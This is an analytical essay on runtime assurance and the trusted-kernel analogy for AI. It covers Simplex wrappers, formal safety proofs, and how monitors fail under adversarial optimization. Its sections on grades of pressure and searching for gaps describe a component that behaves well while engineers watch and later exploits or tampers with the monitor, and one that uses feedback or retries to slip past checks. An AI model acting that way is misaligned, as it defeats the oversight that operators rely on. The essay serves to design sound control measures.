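# Random faults and adversarial optimization: how far the trusted-kernel analogy holds for AI

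## What does a trusted kernel promise, and against what kind of failure?

Runtime assurance lets a safety-critical system use unverified software. A small trusted program checks what that software does while the system runs, and hands control to a simple verified substitute before a mistake can do harm. The idea is old in control engineering, but machine learning has renewed interest in it because a reviewer cannot read a trained neural network line by line like a flight program. NASA and the standards body ASTM have both published guidance on using runtime assurance in aircraft.

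Slagel, White and colleagues analyze a fixed-wing drone in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (unmanned aircraft systems). The drone may follow an AI-generated flight path anywhere inside a circle. A ring around the circle serves as a warning zone, and the drone must not enter the airspace beyond it. When the drone crosses into the ring, a small program takes control from the AI and flies a turn whose shape the engineers know in advance. If the ring is wide enough for that turn at the drone's top speed, the drone stays out of the forbidden airspace regardless of how well the AI flies.

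The AI is the wrapped component. The wrapper is the small trusted part around it: a monitor that checks actions, a fallback that takes over, and isolation that prevents the AI from bypassing them. The circle is the envelope, the set of states the wrapper allows. Some people now want to use this arrangement for AI in general. They reason that if a small verified wrapper can make an aircraft with an unverified component safe, it can do the same for a system built around an AI model. This inference is the trusted-kernel analogy. How far it holds depends on what the wrapper guarantees in avionics and which failures its designers had in mind.

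### Simplex

The usual design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. According to *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998), it was meant to let engineers safely change a machine's control software while the machine was running. The obvious danger then is a bug in the new version.

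A Simplex system pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but is unverified, with a fallback that performs modestly but is supported by a proof or a long record of use. At regular intervals, a monitor checks the system's state against a switching rule. While the state satisfies the rule, the advanced controller's commands go to the motors. When it doesn't, a switch gives the fallback control of the motors. Some designs later return control to the advanced controller. In another of the NASA cases, a drone meets an oncoming aircraft head-on, the fallback moves the drone sideways to a safe distance, and the advanced controller resumes once the two have passed each other.

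Most of the engineering goes into the switching rule, which has to act well before the harm. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that one drone follows another and can close on it at up to 10 metres per second. Its brakes reduce that speed by 5 metres per second every second, and the monitor takes a reading every half second. The follower may come 5 metres closer between two readings and another 10 metres closer while it brakes. To keep the drones at least 20 metres apart, the wrapper must therefore switch at the first reading of 35 metres or less. While proving their version of this example, Slagel and colleagues found that the interval between readings also cannot exceed the time the follower needs to brake from its highest speed to its lowest, which is two seconds with these numbers.

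The calculation uses the top speed, the brakes and the sampling interval, and doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works. A companion paper, *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024), proves the general scheme correct while treating the learned controller as a black box. The scheme still requires a monitor that detects trouble early enough for the fallback to correct it, and a fallback that is trustworthy.

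The principle also applies outside flying, as Sha (2008) shows with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but failed to verify a fast, complicated one. They can still use the fast one if they restrict it and check its output. A small verified routine lets it rearrange the items in the list but never add, delete or alter one. A single-pass check confirms that the result is in order, and a timer stops the program if it overruns. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever replaces the fast program; Sha notes that it could even be a human. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, similarly describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features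 of the other.

A monitor can check a sorted list completely, but it often cannot tell whether a steering command in flight is the right one, and this difference matters a good deal for AI. Sha's solution is a weaker check, which tests whether the resulting state would still lie within the fallback's stability margin. The wrapper rejects any command that might lead out of that margin and allows all others, including poor or pointless ones. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller is based on control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region that the secondary one can handle.

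Sha lists three things engineers must verify for this to work. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple software, the simple software must run on time, and the simple software must function correctly despite every fault in the "fault model", the designers' list of what can go wrong. The first two requirements concern the computer that runs both programs.

### Partitions

Airliners long met those requirements by giving each function, such as the autopilot or the autothrottle, its own computer, so that a fault in one had almost no way to reach another. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a report sponsored in part by the US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA, starts from this arrangement. Separate computers contained faults well but wasted resources, because a large transport aircraft could have as many as 50 processors among its major functions,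 all of which added weight, used power and needed cooling and maintenance. Integrated modular avionics, the newer approach, runs several functions on one shared system, which gives faults new ways to spread. A faulty function may monopolize the processor or write into another function's memory. By Rushby's account, the Phobos I spacecraft was lost when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function.

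A partition closes those routes. It is a share of the computer's memory and time, isolated so that a fault inside it cannot affect other software. Rushby splits the requirement into two dimensions:

- **Spatial partitioning:** software in one partition cannot change the code or private data of another, nor command its private devices.
- **Temporal partitioning:** software in one partition cannot affect the service that another gets from shared resources, which includes how fast the resource works and when, how regularly and for how long the other partition has access to it.

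On an ordinary processor, a hardware unit checks or translates every memory address a program uses. It relies on tables that only the kernel, a small core of system software, may change. The kernel also gives each partition its turn on the processor. When a turn ends, the kernel saves that partition's register contents and loads the next partition's, so each program resumes where it left off.

Rushby's "Gold Standard" for isolation requires a partitioned system to contain faults as well as an idealized version of the old arrangement, in which every partition has its own processor and peripherals and all communication between partitions runs over dedicated lines. He adds an alternative version, which requires that the behaviour and performance of software in one partition be unaffected by software in the others. This version is more useful to developers because they can test and certify a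 program with the neighbouring partitions empty and rely on it to run identically when those partitions are filled. But real functions exchange data, and a heading that one partition sends to the autopilot should affect the autopilot. The alternative version therefore needs an exception for intended communication, which Rushby leaves to further work. Isolation alone gives no protection against a harmful message sent by an approved route, and most of the interesting messages for an AI model travel by such routes.

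Partitioning, as Rushby describes it, controls the hazard that errors in the design or implementation of one function may disturb another that shares its processor. He rejects the common simplification that partitions guard against broken hardware. If a processor fails, a function on it fails whether or not it shares that processor, and only copies on other processors help. Containing brief hardware upsets is, in his words, "a side benefit, not a requirement". He also answers the objection that certification should already have removed design and implementation errors. Certifiers demand less assurance for functions whose failure has milder consequences, and without partitions an error in one of these could bring down a major function. Avionics partitions were therefore meant to contain bugs from the start, so a critic of the trusted-kernel analogy cannot dismiss them as protection against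 random hardware faults.

The same rule of proportion gives an economic reason for partitioning. Under DO-178B, the guidelines for certifying airborne software, Level A is the strictest level and applies to software whose malfunction could contribute to a catastrophe. If a Level A function has no partitions inside it, everything in it needs Level A treatment, including parts that would matter little on their own. The expense discourages engineers from adding safety features such as continuous self-tests or advisory messages to the pilot. With partitions, each piece of software can be certified at its own level. Complexity can also be an obstacle. In Sha's example, the flight guidance system is too complex to be certified above Level C, yet it steers a Level A autopilot, and the flight control system as a whole has to meet Level A.

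### The safety tax

An AI developer faces a worse version of that problem. The safety tax is the money, speed and usefulness given up to make a system safe. If safety meant verifying the model itself, the tax could be enormous. Certifiers cannot check a large neural network the way they check Level A code, and a model simple enough to analyse would probably be much weaker.

A wrapper seems to avoid most of this. Engineers verify the monitor, the fallback and the isolation, all of which are small. They can replace the model with a better one and keep the proof, provided that the physical limits and the interface stay the same. The wrapper doesn't restrict the model inside the envelope. Some performance is still lost. The following drone in the example above has to break off 15 metres before it reaches its true safety distance, and a cautious rule will often switch to the less capable controller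 when the advanced one would have kept the system safe. Engineers can calculate these losses and usually accept them. This estimate assumes that the wrapper can stay small and its margins modest. That assumption is reasonable for bugs, but it needs a separate argument for anything that works against the wrapper.

### What a kernel can withhold

The use of a kernel to argue that a system is safe came from computer security. In 1972 the Anderson Panel proposed the reference monitor, a single isolated mechanism through which every access to data must pass. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, gives three requirements for it. It must enforce the policy correctly and be small enough for complete analysis, it must mediate every access, and it must protect itself from tampering. A security kernel is a stripped-down operating system that meets these requirements on ordinary hardware. Nothing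 outside the kernel then has to be trusted to preserve secrecy. Computer security also had a forerunner of the avionics benchmark of separate computers. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, proposed that designers think of a secure system as a distributed one, safe partly because its components are physically separate and partly because trusted functions mediate between them.

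*Kernels for Safety?* (Rushby, 1989) argues that the kernel structure used to protect secrets can also protect lives, within limits. A kernel can rigorously guarantee that certain faults of commission will not occur, meaning that the system will not do certain things it should not do. It cannot give the same guarantee against faults of omission, in which the system fails to do something it should. Rushby's 1993 survey explains that this is because a kernel influences the software above it only through the facilities it does not provide. If the kernel withholds the only means of sending a message or moving an actuator, that software cannot send the message or move the actuator. But withholding some facilities does not make the software use the remaining ones well. A kernel can force three processes to run in the order "ready, aim, fire", but it cannot ensure that the aim is good.

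Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, states Rushby's condition in a line of logic:

∀α ∈ op*: P(α)

Here op is the set of operations, inside or outside the kernel, op* is the set of all sequences of those operations, and P is the safety property. P must hold after every sequence α. Ammann adds that the kernel must control all the variables that P mentions, since otherwise something outside the kernel could make P false. For his traffic lights, one part of P requires that at least one of any two conflicting directions always shows red during normal operation. A controller that always shows red in every direction meets that requirement, even though it never lets any traffic through.

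An intersection can stay at red for a while, but an aircraft in flight has no such resting state, which is why Rushby's survey treats flight control as the standard example of a system with no safe alternative to normal service. Simplex deals with this by including a fallback controller that can fly the aircraft. Its guarantee therefore extends somewhat further than a pure kernel's, up to the level of service the fallback can provide. Neither Simplex nor a pure kernel guarantees that the advanced controller does its job. For an AI model that writes software or operates a computer, blocking an action often does leave a tolerable resting state, so the analogy holds better there than the aircraft case might suggest, although writing down P is harder than finding such a state.

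The security and safety traditions also made different assumptions about the software outside the kernel. Ammann notes that designers of security kernels assume, in the worst case, that a malicious adversary wrote it to get past the kernel. In *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, Wika and Knight drew on work with an experimental neurosurgical device and designed for surrounding software that is unreliable or has unknown properties. Rushby's formula covers both cases on paper because it quantifies over all sequences of operations. In practice, that coverage depends heavily on whether the list of operations is complete, and an adversary has a reason to look for missing ones.

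### Kinds of fault

Engineers distinguish random faults from systematic ones. A random fault arises from physical processes, such as wear in a component or a cosmic ray flipping a bit, and engineers can describe it with a rate. A systematic fault is an error in specification, design or construction. As Rushby explains in the 1993 survey, it produces a failure every time the right combination of inputs and internal state occurs. These failures still have a frequency, because the inputs vary more or less randomly over time.

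In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues classify faults more finely. They use eight viewpoints, including the phase in which a fault arises, whether it lies inside or outside the system, and whether nature or people caused it. In theory these allow 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. Natural faults occur without human participation. Human-made faults are either nonmalicious or malicious, depending on their objective. Nonmalicious faults include mistakes and deliberate decisions that turn out badly, such as leaving out a protection to save money. Malicious faults are intended to alter how the system functions, and comprise malicious logic, such as Trojan horses and viruses, and intrusion attempts. Any external fault normally needs a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets it do harm. The researchers compare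 an intrusion attempt to a physical disturbance that gets in through missing shielding.

An AI model that has learned to evade its monitor fits this taxonomy badly. If its developers meant no harm, the fault is a nonmalicious development fault, in the same broad class as a typing error. But unlike a typing error, learned behaviour may tend to turn up at the wrapper's weak points. The taxonomy counts "other systems" as well as humans as possible intruders, and gives malicious software as an example, so a scheming model could perhaps be classed as an intruder. For judging a wrapper, it is more useful to sort failures by how they relate to its weaknesses.

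### Three grades of pressure

A gap is an action or input that the wrapper allows although it leads to harm. Ammann's traffic-light example contains one. Real intersections have a hardware unit, separate from the kernel he proposes, that watches the signals and makes them flash if it detects danger. Suppose a traffic engineer specifies 4 seconds of yellow for one direction and then 2 seconds of red for all directions, so 6 seconds must pass before the cross traffic gets a green light. The hardware unit uses the same limit at every intersection and detects a problem only if the total is 2.6 seconds or less. It therefore allows a 5-second change, which the engineer considers unsafe at that intersection.

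Faults that don't target the wrapper's weak points, including random faults and ordinary bugs, are the least challenging for it. A defective controller may produce a delay of 5 seconds, which the unit misses, but it could just as well produce 1 second, which the unit catches, or 9, which only annoys drivers. A bug that yields 5 seconds will do so whenever its conditions recur, but no person or process chose that value because the unit would miss it.

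If a learning algorithm sets the delays and is rewarded for every car that gets through, shorter changes earn more, except that changes of 2.6 seconds or less trigger the flashing mode and earn less. Training would probably settle a little above 2.6 seconds, inside the gap, even if the finished controller has no plan and no representation of the hardware unit. An automated search over controller settings would do the same. Because the process selects behaviour that succeeds at the wrapper's limit, the size of the gap is a poor guide to how often the controller will be in it.

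Deliberate planning is the strongest pressure. A component that can plan might work out what the unit measures, keep to 6 seconds while engineers are watching, and shorten the changes later. Or it might leave the delays unchanged and tamper with the measurement. Both selection by training and deliberate planning count as adversarial optimization, but a planner can combine several small gaps, wait for an opportunity and change its approach when one fails. To design against it, engineers need a threat model, which describes what the adversary wants, what it knows, what it can reach and what resources it has. Rushby's requirements for avionics partitions don't include one, since a faulty autothrottle has no aims to describe.

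## Which guarantees hold whatever the wrapped component does?

The trusted-kernel analogy is strongest for guarantees that cover every command the wrapped component could issue. These guarantees need no threat model. If a proof shows that no sequence of commands can drive a car into an obstacle, the guarantee holds whether a bug, a training process or a deliberate plan produced the sequence. An adversary can at most choose the worst sequence, which the proof already covers.

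Such a guarantee can also replace an impractical amount of testing. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, estimates that a developer would need about 30 billion miles of driving to show statistically that a car's decisions cause no more than one death per billion hours. The developer would have to repeat those miles after any change to the planning software, but a proof that covers all commands would still hold.

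### The Simplex proof

Call a state recoverable if the fallback, taking over there, can keep the system out of harm from then on. Let R be a set of harmless states that the fallback never leaves: from any state in R, its command leads to another state in R. At each check, the monitor knows the current state x and the proposed command u, and it predicts the state f(x, u) at the next check. With b(x) as the fallback's command, the monitor applies one rule:

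next state = f(x, u) if f(x, u) is in R, and f(x, b(x)) otherwise

Suppose the system starts in R. The monitor passes only commands that keep the next state in R. Otherwise it substitutes the fallback's command, which also keeps the next state in R. The same argument applies at every later check, so by induction the system stays in R. The argument doesn't depend on how the component chose u. If the system moves continuously, designers must also rule out harm between checks, which they do by bounding how far the state can drift in that time.

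Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) give a proof of this kind in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*. They also show that the guarantee no longer holds under a natural shortcut used in many monitors, which is to check only that the next state is harmless. In their three-state counterexample, the untrusted controller moves the system into a harmless state from which every command, including the fallback's, leads to harm. Checking more steps ahead doesn't fix this, because the path to harm can be longer too. In their vehicle and aircraft simulations, monitors that used the shortcut sometimes violated safety.

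The correct rule can block a controller that would never do any harm. In a second small example, the untrusted controller would move back and forth between two harmless states forever, but the fallback cannot handle one of them. The monitor therefore rejects every command, because a wrapper that must work for any component cannot assume that the next command will be a good one.

Other researchers have written such proofs in forms a computer can check. *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) treats the choice of command as a move by an opponent called Demon and requires the wrapper to be safe against every move. The machine-checked rule of Slagel and colleagues leaves engineers to prove three things: that the system starts safe, that the fallback can still handle a problem the monitor detects up to one interval late, and that the fallback then keeps the system safe.

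### A braking car

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and a monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds. The fallback brakes at 6 m/s², and the wrapped controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². The monitor's threshold is the shortest distance from the obstacle at which it can safely leave the controller in charge for another 0.1 seconds.

Write v for the speed, τ for the interval between checks, a for the maximum acceleration and b for the braking rate. In the worst case the controller accelerates fully until the next check. The car then covers vτ + ½aτ² and reaches a speed of v + aτ, from which the fallback has to stop it. The distance needed is

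d = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / 2b

= 2 + 0.015 + 20.3² / 12

≈ 36.4 m

If braking began at once, the car would need 20² / 12, or about 33.3 m, to stop. The extra 3 m allows for the worst command. About 2 m of that is the distance the car would travel before the next check even at constant speed, and the possible acceleration adds only about 1 m.

A controller could drive perfectly for a year and then accelerate as hard as it can when the car is 36.5 m from an obstacle. The fallback would take over at the next check, and the car would stop about 14 cm short of the obstacle. The controller's past behaviour makes no difference, because the monitor uses only the current distance and speed. Mobileye's safe-distance rule for one car following another uses the same reasoning. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the rule allows the rear car to do anything during its response time,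 and that the worst it can do is accelerate at its maximum rate.

A monitor that also reads the proposed command can be slightly less restrictive. At 36 m it must reject full acceleration, but it can allow any command from full braking up to an acceleration of about 1.9 m/s², because the car could still stop afterwards.

### From bugs to attackers

Simplex began as protection against faulty upgrades, but its proof applies equally well to sabotage. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012), which Sha co-wrote, points out that the physical system stays safe even if malware infects the complex controller. The Stuxnet worm, which had reprogrammed industrial controllers, motivated the work. Early Simplex designs ran the monitor and the fallback as ordinary programs beside the complex controller, where an attacker who controlled the operating system could reach them. S3A puts both on a separate trusted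 chip.

*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) goes further and assumes an attacker who controls all the software on the main computer, including the operating system. The defence is to restart the computer repeatedly from a clean copy in read-only memory. After each restart, with the network still off, a trusted program calculates how long the physical system could endure the worst possible commands and still be recoverable. The calculation covers all possible control values because nobody can know what the attacker will do. The program then sets a timer on an isolated chip to force the next restart before the safe period runs out, and the computer goes back online only after the timer is set.

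They tried the method on a simulated warehouse heating system and a laboratory helicopter with three degrees of freedom. The warehouse could go up to 6,235 seconds between restarts, because a room heats and cools slowly. The helicopter could go at most 1.23 seconds, so its main controller was available only 64.3% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the warehouse. The guarantee is the same in both cases, but the main controller is available less of the time when the worst commands could do harm more quickly.

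### When the monitor can be wrong

The proofs so far assume that the monitor knows the state exactly and never admits a command by mistake. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) works out what can still be guaranteed without these assumptions. Before each decision, their wrapper fixes the set of actions it will admit. They call an action viable if it meets the safety requirement and leaves the fallback able to take over. For the car at 36 m, the viable actions range from full braking to an acceleration of about 1.9 m/s².

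Suppose a defect makes the monitor also admit accelerations between 2.4 and 2.5 m/s². A controller that picked its commands at random between −6 and 3 m/s² would land in this gap about once in 90 decisions, but one that looked for the gap would land in it every time. A figure that has to hold for every controller must therefore count any such gap as a failure, however narrow.

Their Theorem 1 makes this exact. At any single step, over all possible components,

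highest probability of executing a nonviable proposal = probability that the admitted set contains a nonviable action

A component can get a nonviable proposal executed only if the admitted set contains one, and if it does, some component will propose it. A limit on the probability that a nonviable proposal is executed therefore holds for every component if and only if the probability that the admitted set contains any nonviable proposal is within the same limit. Testing each proposal separately and tolerating a small error rate does not achieve this, because a component can propose again after a rejection.

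The theorem deliberately covers an extreme class of components. A component may see the true state even when the monitor cannot, along with all random disturbances so far and the admitted set. It may coordinate its choices over time, and another component may replace it mid-run. The class includes both ordinary models that drift after retraining and deliberate adversaries. It is hard to think of a more capable opponent within the rules, except one that can foresee future disturbances.

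Under the no-bypass rule, the system executes a proposal only if it is in the admitted set and otherwise engages the fallback. The component has no other channel to the actuators. The set also may not depend on anything the component supplies beyond what is already in the wrapper's own record. Wan and colleagues give the example of a wrapper that waives its check when the component reports high confidence, which an adversary would always do.

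For a whole run, the theorem yields a bound that holds for every component in the class:

probability of a violation ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η

The wrapper can't determine the state exactly, so it works with a set of states that it can't rule out. Γ bounds the chance that the true state ever falls outside this set. εₜ bounds the chance that, at step t, the wrapper admits an action that isn't viable in at least one state in the set. η covers the design's remaining risk, such as a disturbance too strong for the fallback.

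The middle term can grow quickly. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a one-in-a-million chance of error at each check would allow a 3.6% chance of violation per hour. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend an admission step that involves no chance, such as directly calculating that every admitted action is viable in every state of the set, which makes every εₜ zero. In classical Simplex the monitor also has the exact state, so Γ is zero and only η remains.

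Wan and colleagues distinguish the logical strength of the two results. The condition on the admitted set is necessary and sufficient for controlling nonviable proposals. For preventing actual violations, it is only sufficient, and only together with a sound fallback and the no-bypass rule. A nonviable action lacks a guarantee of safety, but it may not cause a violation. If the car accelerates at 2.5 m/s² from 36 m, it will hit a stationary obstacle at about 1.5 m/s, but the obstacle might move away. A wrapper that fails the condition may therefore have a perfect record with one component, but under the theorem that record doesn't guarantee safety with another.

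### Doing without a trusted fallback

For systems with complicated physics, the fallback is often the hardest part to verify. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues remove the need to trust the fallback in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* (cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control machinery). Their wrapper always stores a plan, which is a list of commands it has already checked to keep the system safe indefinitely. At each step, the advanced controller proposes a command, and an unverified fallback extends it into a complete plan. The wrapper simulates the new plan on a model of the system. If the plan is safe indefinitely, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise, or if the check takes too long, the wrapper continues with the stored plan.

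The safety proof now uses induction on the stored plan. The wrapper starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so the system stays safe whatever either controller produces. Engineers need only one safe plan to begin with, which is much easier to find than a fallback that works from every state. For a group of aircraft, the starting plan can be flying in clockwise circles forever.

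Sheikhi and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a large circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks approximating a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. With three aircraft and no wrapper, two of them came within 175 feet of each other. With a wrapper that required 1,500 feet of separation, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. In a run with fifteen aircraft and the wrapper, it was 1,500.5 feet.

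The paper acknowledges that a wrapper rejecting every new plan would be just as safe. A second experiment shows how a safe wrapper can keep robots from their goals. When 13 simulated robots had to cross a circle, none reached its target, because a conflict between any two of them sent the whole group back to the stored plan. After the researchers let the wrapper override robots individually, about 94% arrived. The safety theorem covers both versions, so it doesn't stop an adversary who wants to obstruct the robots rather than cause injury.

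### A neural network under attack

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) attacked the component inside the wrapper, a neural network that set the output voltage of solar panels in a microgrid. A microgrid is a small local power network that can run disconnected from the main grid. The wrapper could fall back on a conventional controller, and had to keep one component of the voltage within 3% of 0.48 kilovolts.

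The wrapper relies on a barrier certificate, a function h of the system's state. h is negative in every unsafe state, and once it is positive, the fallback keeps it from falling below zero. A positive h therefore means the state is recoverable. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor estimates what h will be at the next check if the network's command is carried out, then subtracts the largest possible error in that estimate. The fallback takes over if the result is zero or less, or if the state might leave the range in which the error bound is valid.

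This rule does not make the wrapper switch much earlier than necessary. When the researchers replaced the network with a dummy that kept raising the voltage, the wrapper switched about three checks before the voltage would have passed the limit.

The attack used the network's gradients to search for states in which the network would give a dangerous command. From 100,000 starting points, it found 8, 6 and 5 such states in three grid configurations. The network broke the voltage limit from all 19 states without the wrapper and from none with it.

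The 19 successes add less to the proof than they seem to. As Damare and colleagues describe the search, it looked for states in which the network's command triggers the switch. It was not designed to find a command that breaks the limit without triggering the switch, which is the gap that matters most here. Training could push the network toward such commands, since it heavily penalized every command that triggered the switch. Confidence that no such gap exists has to come from the theorem, which is about a mathematical model of the grid.

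### What the proofs assume

All these guarantees depend on a correct model of the physical system. If the car's brakes deliver 5 m/s² instead of 6, a controller that accelerates at 36.4 m will hit the obstacle at about 8 m/s, even though the monitor worked as designed. In the microgrid study, the voltages in the model and in a detailed simulator differed by at most 0.21%. The wrapper switched on average 0.46% below the limit, so the error was probably tolerable, but the proof does not account for it. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), which describes a wrapper for arbitrary controllers, verifies its certificate on a neural network's approximation of how the system moves under the fallback. A model can also make a proof too easy. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) presents a model whose assumptions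 already rule out a collision, so the proof succeeds without testing the controller.

Engineers can also have the monitor check the model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes monitors that compare the system's actual behaviour with the model's predictions and switch to the fallback when the two diverge. This helps with slow drift, but it may come too late for a driver who discovers that the brakes are weak only by using them. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not cover abrupt changes beyond the assumed disturbances.

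The monitor also needs accurate information about the state, or at least valid bounds on its uncertainty. Abdi and colleagues assume that their attacker can take over all the software running on the main computer but cannot tamper with the sensors themselves. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a wrapper can fail along with the planner if both use the same corrupted camera feed.

The component must have no channel to the world except through the monitor. In a car, every command to the engine, brakes and steering must pass through the monitor, and the component must not be able to bypass the monitor through hardware they share. For an AI model, the text that people read is also a channel.

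The fallback has to work and run on time, as Sha required. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that in the original Simplex design, the guarantee no longer holds if an operating-system fault crashes the monitor or the fallback. Recovery must also still be possible when the fallback takes over. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) proves recovery only for actions without a permanent physical effect, such as a command that the monitor vetoes before it reaches the motors. By the same logic, a wrapper can stop a harmful email only before it is sent.

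Finally, the envelope has to describe the harm that people care about. The microgrid wrapper guards only one component of one voltage, so the network could satisfy it and still cause trouble elsewhere in the grid. Mobileye's rule is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident, but it can't keep the car out of every accident, because a car boxed in by traffic cannot stop others from hitting it. Wan and colleagues assume they have a function that marks each state as a violation or not, and a list of the viable actions in each state. For a car, both follow from distances and speeds. For an AI model that writes software, engineers can write such a function for narrow properties, such as which files a program may open, but they have none for whether the program is harmful.

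## When does a failure probability stop being a bound?

Many wrappers have no proof that covers every command, for example because the monitor is a neural network or depends on noisy sensors. Engineers then test the monitor on many commands, find that it wrongly allows about one in a million, and treat that rate as its failure probability. This estimate is useful while future commands resemble the tested ones. If some process selects commands because they get past the monitor, the estimate can become worthless even though the monitor hasn't changed.

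Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, explain where such numbers come from in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Bugs are systematic faults, so the randomness comes from the inputs and not from the program. If every input has the same chance p of causing a failure, independently of the others, the probability of at least one failure in n inputs is

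1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The failure probability p depends on both the program and its stream of inputs. For a wrapper, p is the share of incoming commands that fall into its gaps. A different stream can have a different p, up to 1 if every command falls into a gap. The measured value therefore bounds the risk only for streams whose commands fall into the gaps no more often than the test commands did.

### Searching for the gap

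Suppose a wrapper accepts 20-bit commands, and exactly one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible commands is a gap. A random command has about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it. By Butler and Finelli's formula, 2²⁰ random tries have about a 63% chance of hitting it at least once. A component that tries each command once is certain to find it within the same number of tries, which takes at most about 29 hours at ten commands per second.

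Now suppose the component learns after each try whether one particular bit was right. It keeps or flips that bit and moves on to the next, so it has the whole command after about 20 tries, or two seconds. Making the gap rarer hardly slows this guided search, although it greatly slows a blind one. With 40-bit commands, trying every command at the same speed would take about 3,500 years, but the guided search would take four seconds.

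The feedback can be implicit, such as a monitor's report of how close a command came to its threshold, or a training reward that rises as commands approach the gap. Real feedback is usually noisier than one correct bit per try, and some gaps give no warning until a command hits them. A real search will often take somewhere between 20 and a million tries, and engineers can't work out where in that range from the failure probability alone.

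A probability remains a bound if it describes randomness that the component can neither see nor influence. If the wrapper moved the gap to a new random place before every try, each try would have a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of succeeding, whatever strategy the component used and whatever it had learned from earlier tries. A secret key gives similar protection as long as no part of it leaks. An ordinary checksum has no secret, so it catches accidental errors much better than forgeries. The probabilities in Wan and colleagues' bound on violations also remain bounds, because each has to hold for every possible component.

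### Trying again

Many systems let an AI model make another proposal after a rejection, or generate several proposals and use one that passes. Wan and colleagues show how this weakens a statistical check. In their Example 1, every available action is bad. The monitor judges each action by a separate noisy measurement and wrongly admits it with probability α, here 5%. The component submits one action after another until the monitor admits one. After k proposals, the probability that a bad action has passed is

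1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

which is 0.40 for 10 proposals and 0.92 for 50. No bad intent is necessary, since any component that retries with varied proposals has the same effect.

The formula assumes that the monitor's errors on different proposals are independent, which holds in the example because each proposal has its own measurement. Wan and colleagues also give the two extremes. In the worst case, the errors never coincide, so each new proposal adds its full 5% to the failure probability. At the other extreme, the errors coincide completely, as when one unlucky measurement would lead the monitor to admit every proposal, and retrying does not raise the failure probability.

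| Proposals | Independent errors | Errors that never coincide | Errors that always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 100% | 5% |

A designer who doesn't know which column applies has to plan for the worst one. To keep the total failure probability at 5% over 50 proposals, the monitor can admit each bad proposal with a probability of at most 0.1%, and the wrapper must enforce the limit of 50. This is also why Wan and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns the whole set of admitted actions rather than single proposals.

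The same arithmetic applies to the monitor's estimates of the world. Suppose it estimates 13 quantities, such as positions and speeds, and gives each an interval that contains the true value 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 13 intervals contain their true values only about 51% of the time.

### Small risks that add up

A wrapper can also keep the risk at each step within a limit and still allow an unacceptable risk overall. The clearest results on this problem are about shields, wrappers that use a model of the system to block dangerous actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies them in Markov decision processes, models in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities.

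A classical shield allows an action only if it leaves the lowest achievable risk unchanged. Where perfect safety is possible, it therefore blocks every action that might lead to harm, however small the chance. This can rule out nearly every action. In one test, an agent had to cross a slippery corridor with a pit in it, and the classical shield allowed only 2% of the actions that a reward-seeking agent proposed.

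A δ-shield is more lenient. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of eventual harm that any behaviour can achieve from state s, and Q(s, a) the lowest that remains achievable after taking action a there. The shield allows the action if

δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V(s)

With δ = 0.5, the shield allows an action to at most double the lowest achievable risk. But it measures that risk from the current state, so after a risky step it compares the next one against a higher risk. If the lowest achievable risk starts at 0.1% and the component can double it at each step, it can reach 51.2% after nine steps, and the shield would then allow a tenth step that makes harm certain.

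Heck and colleagues use a smaller example, in which a component makes two choices and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk of harm. In each choice it can act safely or accept an extra 10% risk. Either gamble alone raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows both. Taking both raises the risk to 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. If the overall limit is 20%, the component may take one gamble but not both, so the shield needs a record of the first choice to determine whether to allow a gamble at the second.

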